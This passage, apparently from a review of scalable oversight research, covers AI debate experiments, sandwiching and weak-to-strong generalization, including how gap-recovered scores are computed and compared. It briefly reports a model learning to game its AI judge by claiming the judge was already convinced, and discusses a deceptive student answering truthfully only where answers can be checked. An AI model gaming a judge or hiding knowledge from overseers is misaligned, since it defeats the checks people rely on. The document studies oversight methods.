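They had said what strong evidence for debate would look like, and they acknowledged that they had not found it. They remained optimistic, partly because nobody had trained these models to debate and partly because developers train models to answer questions directly, which could put the debate judges at a disadvantage. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker called the same results "a little bit disappointing" and proposed investing as much in debate as developers invest in RLHF. Both responses treat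 the poor scores as a reason to do more work on debate. That is reasonable up to a point, since debate is a proposal for training models, but it also means that no test of models that haven't been trained to debate could be strong evidence against it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a better idea of when debate helps. It used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposed the answer and defended it, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether to agree. The judge then ruled on whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the judge heard only the proposer, which always argued for its own answer.

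They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table shows how much debate improved this score over consultancy and what share of problems each model could solve alone.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
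| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gains are statistically significant for the first, fourth and fifth pairs. The gap in solving ability does not explain this pattern, because it is about nine points for both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often just summarised the critic. When its verdict was correct, it had checked the answer 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% of the time after debate.

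Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving wrong answers teaches a model to produce more of them. But the result comes from only five pairs and depends somewhat on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7.3.

This experiment is close to the test proposed in reply to Greenblatt, but it compares debate with consultancy rather than with the judge's own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five times as many puzzles as Gemini 3 Flash, and its debates helped the weaker model. On this evidence, Greenblatt was probably right to suspect that earlier models were too weak to judge debates well.

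*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human judges without hiding any text from them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges answered each question before and after the debate, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. It is encouraging that debate corrected false beliefs, but judges were still often wrong, and guessing would have scored 50%.

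Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Model judges in the same study had less room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Researchers have also begun to train models with debate on tasks without hidden text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn mathematics from an AI judge's verdicts. A model trained without a critic learned to game the judge, for instance by writing that the judge was already convinced. Training with a critic reduced this behaviour. Accuracy fell when the judge was weakened, but letting the first debater answer the critic recovered almost all of the loss. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches from debates between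 untrained models made no measurable difference. Rebuttals may therefore matter more once models have learned to use them, as Kenton and colleagues had hoped.

### Missing text and missing skill

Verified quotations give a judge who cannot read the story some of the missing information, but a judge who lacks skill may already have all the information. For example, quoting a line of a program will not help a reviewer who can see the whole program but cannot follow it.

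Much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments seems to come from finding the right passages. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It did best with quotations alone, since adding arguments gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. It did worst with arguments alone, and Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations the dishonest debater could make up a different story. The double consultancy results are consistent with this, since the judge gained far more from seeing evidence for both answers than from reading rebuttals.

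The dataset may favour this kind of help. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long documents, includes corrected QuALITY questions and reports that most of them could be answered by extracting paragraphs from the story. Michael and colleagues tried to avoid easy cases by choosing questions that earlier readers had said required more than a sentence or two of context.

A quotation does not always show which answer is right, even in these stories. In "The Cool War", Pashkov says that he favours disturbances near the United States, and a judge who saw only that line would pick the wrong answer. The judge needed evidence from later in the story to work out that Pashkov might not mean it. Judging these debates takes some reasoning, but an ordinary reader who can see the right passages can do it.

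When the judge lacks skill, the critic has the harder task of finding a smaller problem that the judge can solve. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of the 2026 code and logic study by the same team, includes an example. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of nodes, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposed program treated the task as impossible only if s was smaller than the number of nodes, n. The judge checked the program against the problem's sample cases and approved it.

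The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the most compact tree has one subtree of size 3 and two of size 1, so the total is at least 5, but the program would accept a target of 3. The judge checked the sum for three nodes, confirmed the mistake and changed its verdict, none of which required it to be able to solve the original problem.

A correct objection does not always persuade the judge. In one case from the same study, the critic said that another program gave the wrong answer when n was zero. The judge could have checked this by following a few lines of code. Instead, it wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero, which was false, and rejected the objection with high confidence. A verified quotation would not have helped, since the judge could already see the whole program.

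Some problems may not break down into checkable parts. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense, so the judge learned little about whether the answer was right when a critic refuted a step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. It finds that this works better than debate when the judge is much weaker, though the method still depends on such points existing.

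The analogy with missing text fits some real oversight problems well. An AI agent that has spent two days in a large codebase has seen thousands of files and test results that its reviewer has not. Software could verify quotations from those records as it does for a story, and the hidden-text studies suggest that an opposing agent would help the reviewer find the relevant ones. The analogy is much weaker for judging whether a research plan is sound, because the reviewer could read every word of the plan and still not know. Radhakrishnan expected gaps in ability to be more relevant to the eventual problem than gaps in information, but thought information gaps would be easier to study first.

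### Whether the stories still work as a test

Researchers have continued to use this setup since the first studies. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, used debates on QuALITY stories hidden from the judge to develop better debating strategies. Models have become much better at reading comprehension since the dataset appeared in 2021.

In the study by Khan and colleagues, which offered two answers per question, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. This leaves little room to tell newer models apart. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes such tests harder by giving a model several questions about a passage and one shared list of answers to match with them. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fairly recent model, matched every question correctly in only 52% of the groups, which contained five questions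 on average.

Better reading comprehension in models does not harm the debate experiments, because the debaters are supposed to be experts. Even the best human debaters missed useful evidence. In 46% of the human debates that ended with the wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use an important passage well. A model that understands the story perfectly should make fewer of these mistakes, although it would also be better at lying.

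Memorisation is a more serious problem, because a judge that has memorised the story is no longer blind. Michael and colleagues used only public-domain stories from Project Gutenberg, and warned that GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. This did not affect their results because all their judges were people, but they expected it to be a problem for later studies with AI judges.

Testing a judge blind is a simple way to check whether it is answering from memory. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story in 2024, no better than guessing, so there was no sign that it had memorised the text. But a higher score would not prove memorisation, because people who had never seen the stories scored 60% from the questions and answers alone.

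How much newer models remember probably varies from story to story. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised books that were popular on the web more than other books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found large differences between books and between models. On its measure of how much text can be extracted, Llama 3 70B scored 37% for *A Game of Thrones* but less than 1% for *A Visit from the Goon Squad*. The older Llama 2 70B scored 3% for *A Game of Thrones*. Obscure science fiction from old magazines is probably closer to the low end of this range, but memorisation generally increases from one generation of models to the next, which is a reason to test each new judge.

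If a judge remembers the stories, debate has less room to improve the judge's accuracy. Suppose a blind judge gets 85% right and the ceiling is 92.5%. Debate could then add at most 7.5 percentage points, which is three or four answers on the 47 questions Khan and colleagues used in their main test with people.

The blind-judge check could also fail to detect that a model remembers a story. The model might not recall the story from the question alone but recognise it when a debater quotes a distinctive sentence or names a minor character. Its improvement after the debate would then look like successful oversight even if the arguments had not helped. Human judges who have not read the stories avoid this difficulty. Unpublished stories would be safer when the judge is a model, but someone would have to write them and a new set of questions about them.

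## Training experiments with a weak model as supervisor

Experiments with human overseers are slow. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues worked for several weeks, which is too long for a researcher to spend on each of ten oversight methods. In 2022, Samuel Bowman, first author of the sandwiching study, asked when a deliberately weakened model could replace the non-expert. Bowman called this "artificial sandwiching" and expected it to cut the time needed to test an idea from weeks to hours.

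Bowman also pointed out that if a small chatbot oversees a larger one of the same kind and both are trying to be helpful, the small one does best by asking the large one for the answer and accepting it. The results would look good even though no oversight had taken place. Debate avoids this problem because the experimenter tells one of the debaters to defend the wrong answer.

A year later, Burns and colleagues found another way to stop the supervisor from deferring to the model it supervises. In their experiments, the weak model labels examples without consulting the strong model, which is then trained on those labels. The strong model may still learn to copy its supervisor. Most oversight methods try to improve the overseer's judgement, but Burns and colleagues left it unchanged and measured how far the trained model could outperform its supervisor.

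### The three training runs

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, so they had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family that is about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, including SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They turned each question into several yes-or-no questions, each asking whether one proposed answer is correct. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%.

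They then split the data in half and trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels for the first half. The small model labelled the second half by giving each proposed answer a probability of being correct, such as 70%. They trained the large model, the strong student, only on these probabilities, and trained another copy of it on the correct labels to set the ceiling. Most papers give the resulting performance gap recovered (PGR) as a percentage.

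On the language tasks, the team decided when to stop training by measuring how well the student matched the weak labels on examples it had not trained on, because a real overseer would have no correct answers to check against. While developing their methods, however, they did check scores against the correct answers many times. To limit the effect of these checks, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of the development work.

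### What the students recovered

On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Larger students recovered more than smaller ones. This is encouraging because the models people will need to supervise are getting larger.

The trend was the opposite in chess, where the models had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. It was above 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but near zero when the smallest models supervised.

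The third task is the closest to how companies train chatbots. RLHF depends on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had collected for training ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors.

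Burns and colleagues took this as evidence about RLHF itself. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, they concluded that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. In the conference version, they changed "will likely" to "may". The weaker wording seems right for a result from a single private dataset. The reference labels in this task are also human preferences, so a student with a PGR of 100% would only match a model trained directly on human judgement, including the mistakes people tend to make.

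### Three ways to raise the score

Burns and colleagues tried three main methods for improving on these results. The most successful was the confidence loss, which rewards the student for holding to its own opinion. In ordinary training, each example pulls the student's probability towards the supervisor's. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

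The student's own answer is its current probability turned into a yes (1) or no (0), and α is the weight on that answer. Suppose the supervisor assigns a 30% probability to a proposed answer being correct, and the student assigns 80%. The student's answer counts as 1, so with α at 0.5 the target is 0.65. Training towards this target lowers the student's probability but keeps its answer at yes, whereas ordinary training would have pulled it towards no.

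The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student some time to learn the task before its own predictions count for much. In each batch, the half of the examples to which the student gives the highest probabilities of yes counts as yes. This rule uses the fact that the experimenters had arranged for half of the correct labels to be yes, and it is only practical when there are few possible answers.

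With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students.

In bootstrapping, the weak model trains a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest student. Using two intermediate models improved the chess results considerably, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with reward models. This makes sense because chess was the only task on which students did much better with a supervisor close to their own size.

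For reward models, the team tried generative fine-tuning. Before seeing any weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations, which included both good and bad answers, with no information about which ones people preferred. This was meant to make the subject more prominent in the student's internal representations. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even after the team gave the ceiling model the same extra training. It reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best point, which they needed the correct labels to identify.

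None of the methods worked on every task, and the experimenters learned which method suited each task by scoring the results against correct answers. An overseer without those answers could have chosen the confidence loss for a task where it makes results worse.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues described two main ways in which their experiments differ from the real problem, both of which could make the results look too good. First, future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they could fit human labels perfectly by learning to predict people's mistakes. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

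The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end.

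Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues were not entirely reassured, because small models' mistakes may just be hard for large models to fit. To test what happens when copying is easy, they added the supervisor's label to every question in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

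In another test, they kept the share of wrong labels the same and changed which labels were wrong. When the errors were random, students had no pattern to learn and could do much better than their labels. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly. Li and Cai (2026) prove a related result in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For simple linear learners, a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits, so a more accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher.

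Human errors are unlikely to be random. Many of the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers treated claims as confirmed when they found no evidence against them, and a model could easily learn this pattern. A high PGR with a small model as supervisor is therefore weak evidence of how well a student would do with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this directly by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model.

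### What the student already knew

The second difference is pretraining leakage. The strong models learned from text by people who could already do the tasks. Questions much like those in SciQ almost certainly appear on the web, and GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players. If a future model learns something that no person knows, that knowledge won't have appeared in its training text and may be harder to draw out.

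The strongest evidence of leakage came from few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples in its instructions and receives no training. Burns and colleagues gave models five examples for each of seven language tasks. Five examples cannot teach a model much science, so a model that does well with them must have known most of it already. For the largest models, five correct examples worked about as well as full training on correct labels for many of the tasks. Five examples labelled by the weak supervisor matched or beat ordinary training on the weak labels, though training with the confidence loss was usually better.

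In chess, some students trained with a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model without any training. Their PGR could still be positive, because its floor is the supervisor's accuracy rather than the student's accuracy before training.

One reader thought these curves showed that leakage was responsible for much of the result and that the supervisor only drew out knowledge the student already had. Burns and colleagues would partly agree, since they expected weak labels to work by drawing out existing knowledge. It is still disputed whether this would be as easy with knowledge that nobody has ever written down.

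Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report scores for untrained students, which show how much difference the starting point can make. In one case, a model with 1 billion parameters labelled quiz questions for a model with 13 billion:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 74.7% |
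| Student after training on correct labels | 81.2% |

With the supervisor's score as the floor, training on weak labels recovers 83% of the gap, but the student had already covered 81% of it before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's score as the floor, which puts the same result at 12%. Unlike OpenAI's supervisors, this one had not been trained on correct labels for the task, which lowers its score and widens the difference between the two percentages. But in any study that leaves out the untrained student's score, performance attributed to the supervisor may have come from pretraining.

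Burns and colleagues addressed the worry about leakage with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images and so had never seen an example of the task. They trained a simple classifier on top of each DINO model, using AlexNet's labels for images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show.

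AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The smaller student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%.

A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having read anyone else's answers. But the DINO models did not change during this training, so everything the students used was already in those models' representations of the images. The experiment also used categories such as animals and household objects, which are visible in a photograph. It is much less clear that a model would represent something like "this code is safe to run" as distinctly.

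In some cases the supervisor may contribute knowledge of its own, beyond reminding the student of what it already knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is 60% accurate could reach 75% by training on labels from a supervisor that is only 70% accurate. It proposes that the two models know different things, and tests this explanation on 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks. The supervisor must know something the student does not, which will be less common as the student's lead in ability grows.

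*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when in pretraining students begin to outperform their supervisors. The study used 154 versions of the model Pythia and 317 of OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. A smaller model of about 1 billion parameters labelled pairs of chatbot answers, and each saved version trained on those labels.

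Students built on the earliest versions of the model did not outperform the supervisor. Results improved with more pretraining, then levelled off. Students did best when a simple classifier could already find the relevant concept in the model's internal representations. This supports the view that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, although the design made a result like this likely. Yao and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed model, as in the DINO experiment, so the students could not have learned new concepts from the labels.

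### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a research organisation that works on openly available models, repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, while on four others every model scored almost perfectly. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

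EleutherAI's attempts to increase it were less successful. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The two models were also in the size range where the original study had found little benefit. EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, changing the training objective in other ways, and removing labels that looked wrong given the student's internal representations. None of these helped consistently. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

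Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a larger student and got some improvement by ignoring the supervisor's labels on questions the student could probably answer correctly. They trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When the predicted chance was high, they trained it on its own answer. Otherwise they used the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

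The student was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives PGR for two supervisors on three datasets.

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Ordinary | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
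| Qwen-1.8B | Selective | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The selective method did best in every column, but most differences between methods were smaller than the differences between datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its GPT-2 supervisor, probably because the student was wrong often enough that reinforcing its own predictions did harm. The same method raised PGR to nearly 80% in the original study, so testing it on only one dataset could be very misleading.

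The selective method also needs correct labels from another dataset, because the student has to learn when its own answers are likely to be right. Lang and colleagues used ARC, a set of school science questions. This is reasonable if people can label easier questions reliably, but what the student learns from them then has to transfer to harder ones. In their tests, it transferred fairly well to SciQ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student trained only on ARC predicted which answers it would get right no better than chance.

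### When the student writes the answer

Yes-or-no questions are very different from the million lines of code that motivated this research. Chess was the only task in the original study that required the student to produce an answer rather than judge one. Later researchers have used mathematics problems, for which the student writes a full solution.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had small chat models supervise much larger models that had only been pretrained. Their method has two stages. In the first, the small model solves each problem ten times and takes its most common answer. If eight of the ten attempts agree, the confidence in that answer is 80%. The large model trains only on problems where this confidence is high enough.

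The filter removes many wrong answers, but it also removes most of the hard problems. At the strictest settings, the share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. In the second stage, the newly trained large model therefore attempts the discarded problems, and its most consistent answers go into the training set. A fresh copy of the large model then trains on the expanded set.

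The table gives PGR on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Supervisor and student | Test | Ordinary training | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

A PGR above 100% means that the student did better than the model trained on correct solutions, so the "ceiling" was not the best score the large model could reach. One possible reason is that a chat model's worked solutions are easier to learn from than the ones in the dataset. The large percentages also make the improvement look bigger than it is. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, and the gap between floor and ceiling was only about 5.6 percentage points.

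Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a different filter. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. In one test on mathematics problems, the supervisor was right about 4% of the time, and the student was right 10.9% of the time before training. The student reached 22.0% after training on the filtered answers and 22.9% after training on correct answers.

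By their measure, which uses the untrained student's performance as the baseline, filtered answers recovered about 90% of the benefit of correct labels in all four pairings of supervisor and student. Unfiltered answers recovered between 73% and 85%. In the main mathematics test of the filter, about 30% of the supervisor's answers were still wrong after filtering. A student that can learn almost as much from these answers as from correct ones is probably learning how to use abilities it already has.

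Filtering looked much less promising in 2023, when Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about and found that this helped only when the labels were very poor. The later filters seem to work because they use better signs of a correct answer, such as agreement between repeated attempts. But the network Uzunoğlu and colleagues used became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from quiz questions to chess puzzles.

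PGR therefore holds up on some tasks in which the student writes the answer, but in all of them a program can check the final answer or move against a key. Open-ended work such as giving medical advice has no such key. The original confidence loss would not work there either, since it depends on choosing between a few fixed answers.

### Honesty and safety

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervision would eventually draw out a strong model's knowledge of whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, or whether some code contains a hidden vulnerability. Their 22 language datasets include four on ethics, with questions such as whether an excuse is reasonable and labels that most people would accept. When EleutherAI repeated the experiment, all its models were almost perfect on three of these four, so there was no gap to recover.

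The reward model task is closer to the aim, and it gave the lowest PGR in the original study. Yao and colleagues later used public data for similar tasks, in which the student picked the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot answers. After enough pretraining, students outperformed their supervisors on both. Yao and colleagues reported accuracy instead of PGR, so their results are hard to compare with the original PGR of 10%. Their harmlessness task tested whether a model can recognise a harmless answer, but a model that can do so may still give harmful ones.

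Training a chatbot with a reward model is a harder test of the reward model than measuring its accuracy. The chatbot learns to write whatever scores well, so it tends to find the reward model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not study this step and listed it as future work. A reward model with a high PGR could still train a chatbot poorly if its remaining mistakes are easy to exploit.

These experiments also assume that the student has no reason to hide what it knows. Burns and colleagues state that their plan relies on pretrained models being capable but not yet deceptive. Lang and colleagues warn that strong models may deceive weak supervisors, in which case a student's own report of what it knows might be unreliable. A dishonest student could give correct answers wherever people can check them and false ones elsewhere. Its PGR would still be high, because researchers can calculate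 PGR only where they have the correct answers.

EleutherAI point out that even if a model happens to learn the right thing from weak labels, someone still has to confirm this using a signal more reliable than those labels.

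## Whether scores from different studies can be compared

### Verdicts and trained models

Sandwiching and debate experiments usually score the overseer's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong experiments score a model trained on flawed verdicts. Researchers can express either result as the fraction of a performance gap recovered, but a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose overseers judge whether programs are safe. They are right 60% of the time without help, and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 95% of the time. Method A raises the overseers' accuracy to 90%, but their remaining mistakes are all of one kind, such as approving unsafe programs that print a reassuring message. Method B raises it only to 70%, but the mistakes are random. Burns and colleagues found that strong models learn patterned mistakes more easily than random ones, so training a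 model on the verdicts from Method A could do more damage.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 90% | 70% |
| Gap fraction of the verdicts (floor 60%) | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 90% | 94% |
| PGR of the trained model (floor is the verdicts' accuracy) | 0 | 0.96 |

Method A's verdicts are much more accurate, but Method B produces the better model. PGR exaggerates how much better Method B's model is because it uses verdict accuracy as its floor. If an oversight method raised verdict accuracy from 70% to 85% and the trained model's accuracy from 88% to 90%, PGR would still fall from 0.72 to 0.5.

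*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) studies a simple mathematical setting in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. It shows that with enough labels, the strong model can learn the task even when those labels are almost as bad as random guesses.

Bowman and colleagues argued that success with verdicts is nearly as good as success with a trained model, because the verdicts could probably serve as training data, given enough of them and a large enough model. Their participants answered 100 questions per task with the assistant's help, whereas Burns and colleagues used 50,000 chess puzzles to train each student. Collecting that many human verdicts would be very expensive, which is probably one reason studies with people rarely include the training step. To compare oversight methods directly, researchers would train copies of the same model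 on each method's verdicts and report the copies' accuracy.

### Converting the results to gap fractions

The 2022 sandwiching study did not report what fraction of the performance gap was recovered, but this is easy to calculate from its QuALITY scores. The ceiling for every calculation is 93.5%, the accuracy of readers with unlimited time.

| Result | Floor | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Person with model, 76.8% | Person alone, 48.6% | 0.63 |
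| Person with model, 76.8% | Best model result alone, 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Four people with model, by vote, 86.0% | Four people alone, by vote, 50.0% | 0.83 |
| Four people with model, by vote, 86.0% | Best model result alone, 66.9% | 0.72 |

The first fraction measures how much the assistant helped the people, and the second measures how much the people added to the assistant. The ceiling comes from a majority vote, so only the third row uses votes for all three scores. The experiment looks more than twice as successful in that row as in the second.

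Voting can also lower the fraction. On the MMLU exam questions, it falls from 0.55 for individuals to 0.50 for votes, with the experts' estimated 90% as the ceiling. Voting raised the floor, which is the unaided group's score, by almost nine points and the assisted group's score by less than three.

For debate, Khan and colleagues provide their own floors and, for GPT-4-Turbo, a ceiling.

| Judge | Result | Floor | Ceiling | Gap fraction |
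|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Debate, 75.6% | Blind, 48% | 92.5% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy, 54% | Blind, 48% | 92.5% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Debate, 75.6% | Consultancy, 54% | 92.5% | 0.56 |
| People | Debate, 88% | Blind, 60% | 89% to 100% | 0.97 to 0.70 |
| People | Debate, 88% | Consultancy, 78% | 89% to 100% | 0.91 to 0.45 |

The last two rows give ranges because 89% is only a lower limit for the human ceiling. With the blind judge as the floor, people recover more of the gap than GPT-4-Turbo does, whatever the true ceiling is. With consultancy as the floor, either could recover more.

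The first rows of the two tables give almost the same fraction, 0.63 and 0.62, from floors of 48.6% and 48%. The similarity is a coincidence, and the fractions don't show that debate and chatting with an assistant work equally well. Guessing among the sandwiching study's four answers would have scored 25%, so its floor of 48.6% reflects some reading, whereas the debate study's floor of 48% is no better than guessing between two answers. The ceilings also differ, since one is a vote among human readers and the other is a single model's accuracy.

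Even within a single paper, fractions can measure different things. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a strong model's internal representations, and it reached 72% accuracy. The whole model, trained on correct labels, reached 82%. When they first trained the whole model on weak labels and then trained the classifier on correct ones, the classifier reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find in the model's representations. This 60% is not a PGR, and an overseer could not have achieved it, because the last step uses correct labels.

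### How precise a gap fraction is

Every gap fraction combines three measured scores, and each has some error. Write g for the gap between ceiling and floor. An increase of one point in the result raises the PGR by 1/g. An increase of one point in the ceiling lowers it by PGR/g, and an increase of one point in the floor lowers it by (1 − PGR)/g. If the errors are independent and each score has a standard error of s, the squares of these effects add up, so approximately:

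standard error of PGR = (s / g) × √(1 + (1 − PGR)² + PGR²)

If the PGR is 0.5 and each score has a standard error of one point, the standard error of the PGR is 0.06 for a 20-point gap and 0.31 for a 4-point gap. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side. For the 4-point gap, it runs from below 0 to above 1, so the experiment could not show whether the student had recovered none of the gap or all of it.

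Measuring accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,600 test questions if accuracy is 80%, or 2,500 if it is 50%. The sandwiching study had 100 questions in each condition, so the standard error is 3.5 points for the assisted vote and 5 points for the unaided vote. Its gap fraction of 0.83 therefore has a standard error of about 0.08, even if the ceiling is known exactly. This error is fairly small for such a short test because the gap is large, at 43.5 points.

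Researchers often test all three models on the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated and partly cancel. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the error of the PGR is about 30% smaller than it would be with uncorrelated scores. But results also vary between training runs, and an error estimate based only on the number of test questions leaves this out.

The formula is unreliable when the gap is not much larger than its own error, which is about 1.4 times s for independent scores. If the true gap is two points and s is one point, one experiment could easily measure a gap of 0.6 points and another a gap of 3.4. The same improvement would then look more than five times as large in the first experiment as in the second.

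### Scores above 1 and below 0

A PGR above 1 may be due to chance. In the mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues, one Llama 3 student had a PGR of 1.21 on a gap of only 5.6 points. With a one-point error on each score, that PGR would have an error of 0.28, so the student may not have passed the ceiling.

A student can also genuinely score above the ceiling, because the ceiling is only the score of one training run. Lang and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper limit only for methods that use weak labels alone.

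Studies also train their ceiling models on different data. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the ceiling model correct labels for both the supervisor's examples and the student's. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives it correct labels for the student's examples only. The first ceiling will usually be higher, so the same student would get a lower PGR against it.

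A new training method can change the ceiling too. Suppose the floor is 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, so PGR is 0.5. If extra practice on the subject then raises both the student and the ceiling model by four points, PGR is 0.7 with the old ceiling but 0.58 with the new one. When Burns and colleagues tested generative fine-tuning, they used a ceiling model that had also received it. They also ran a version in which the supervisors received the extra fine-tuning, and PGR still improved.

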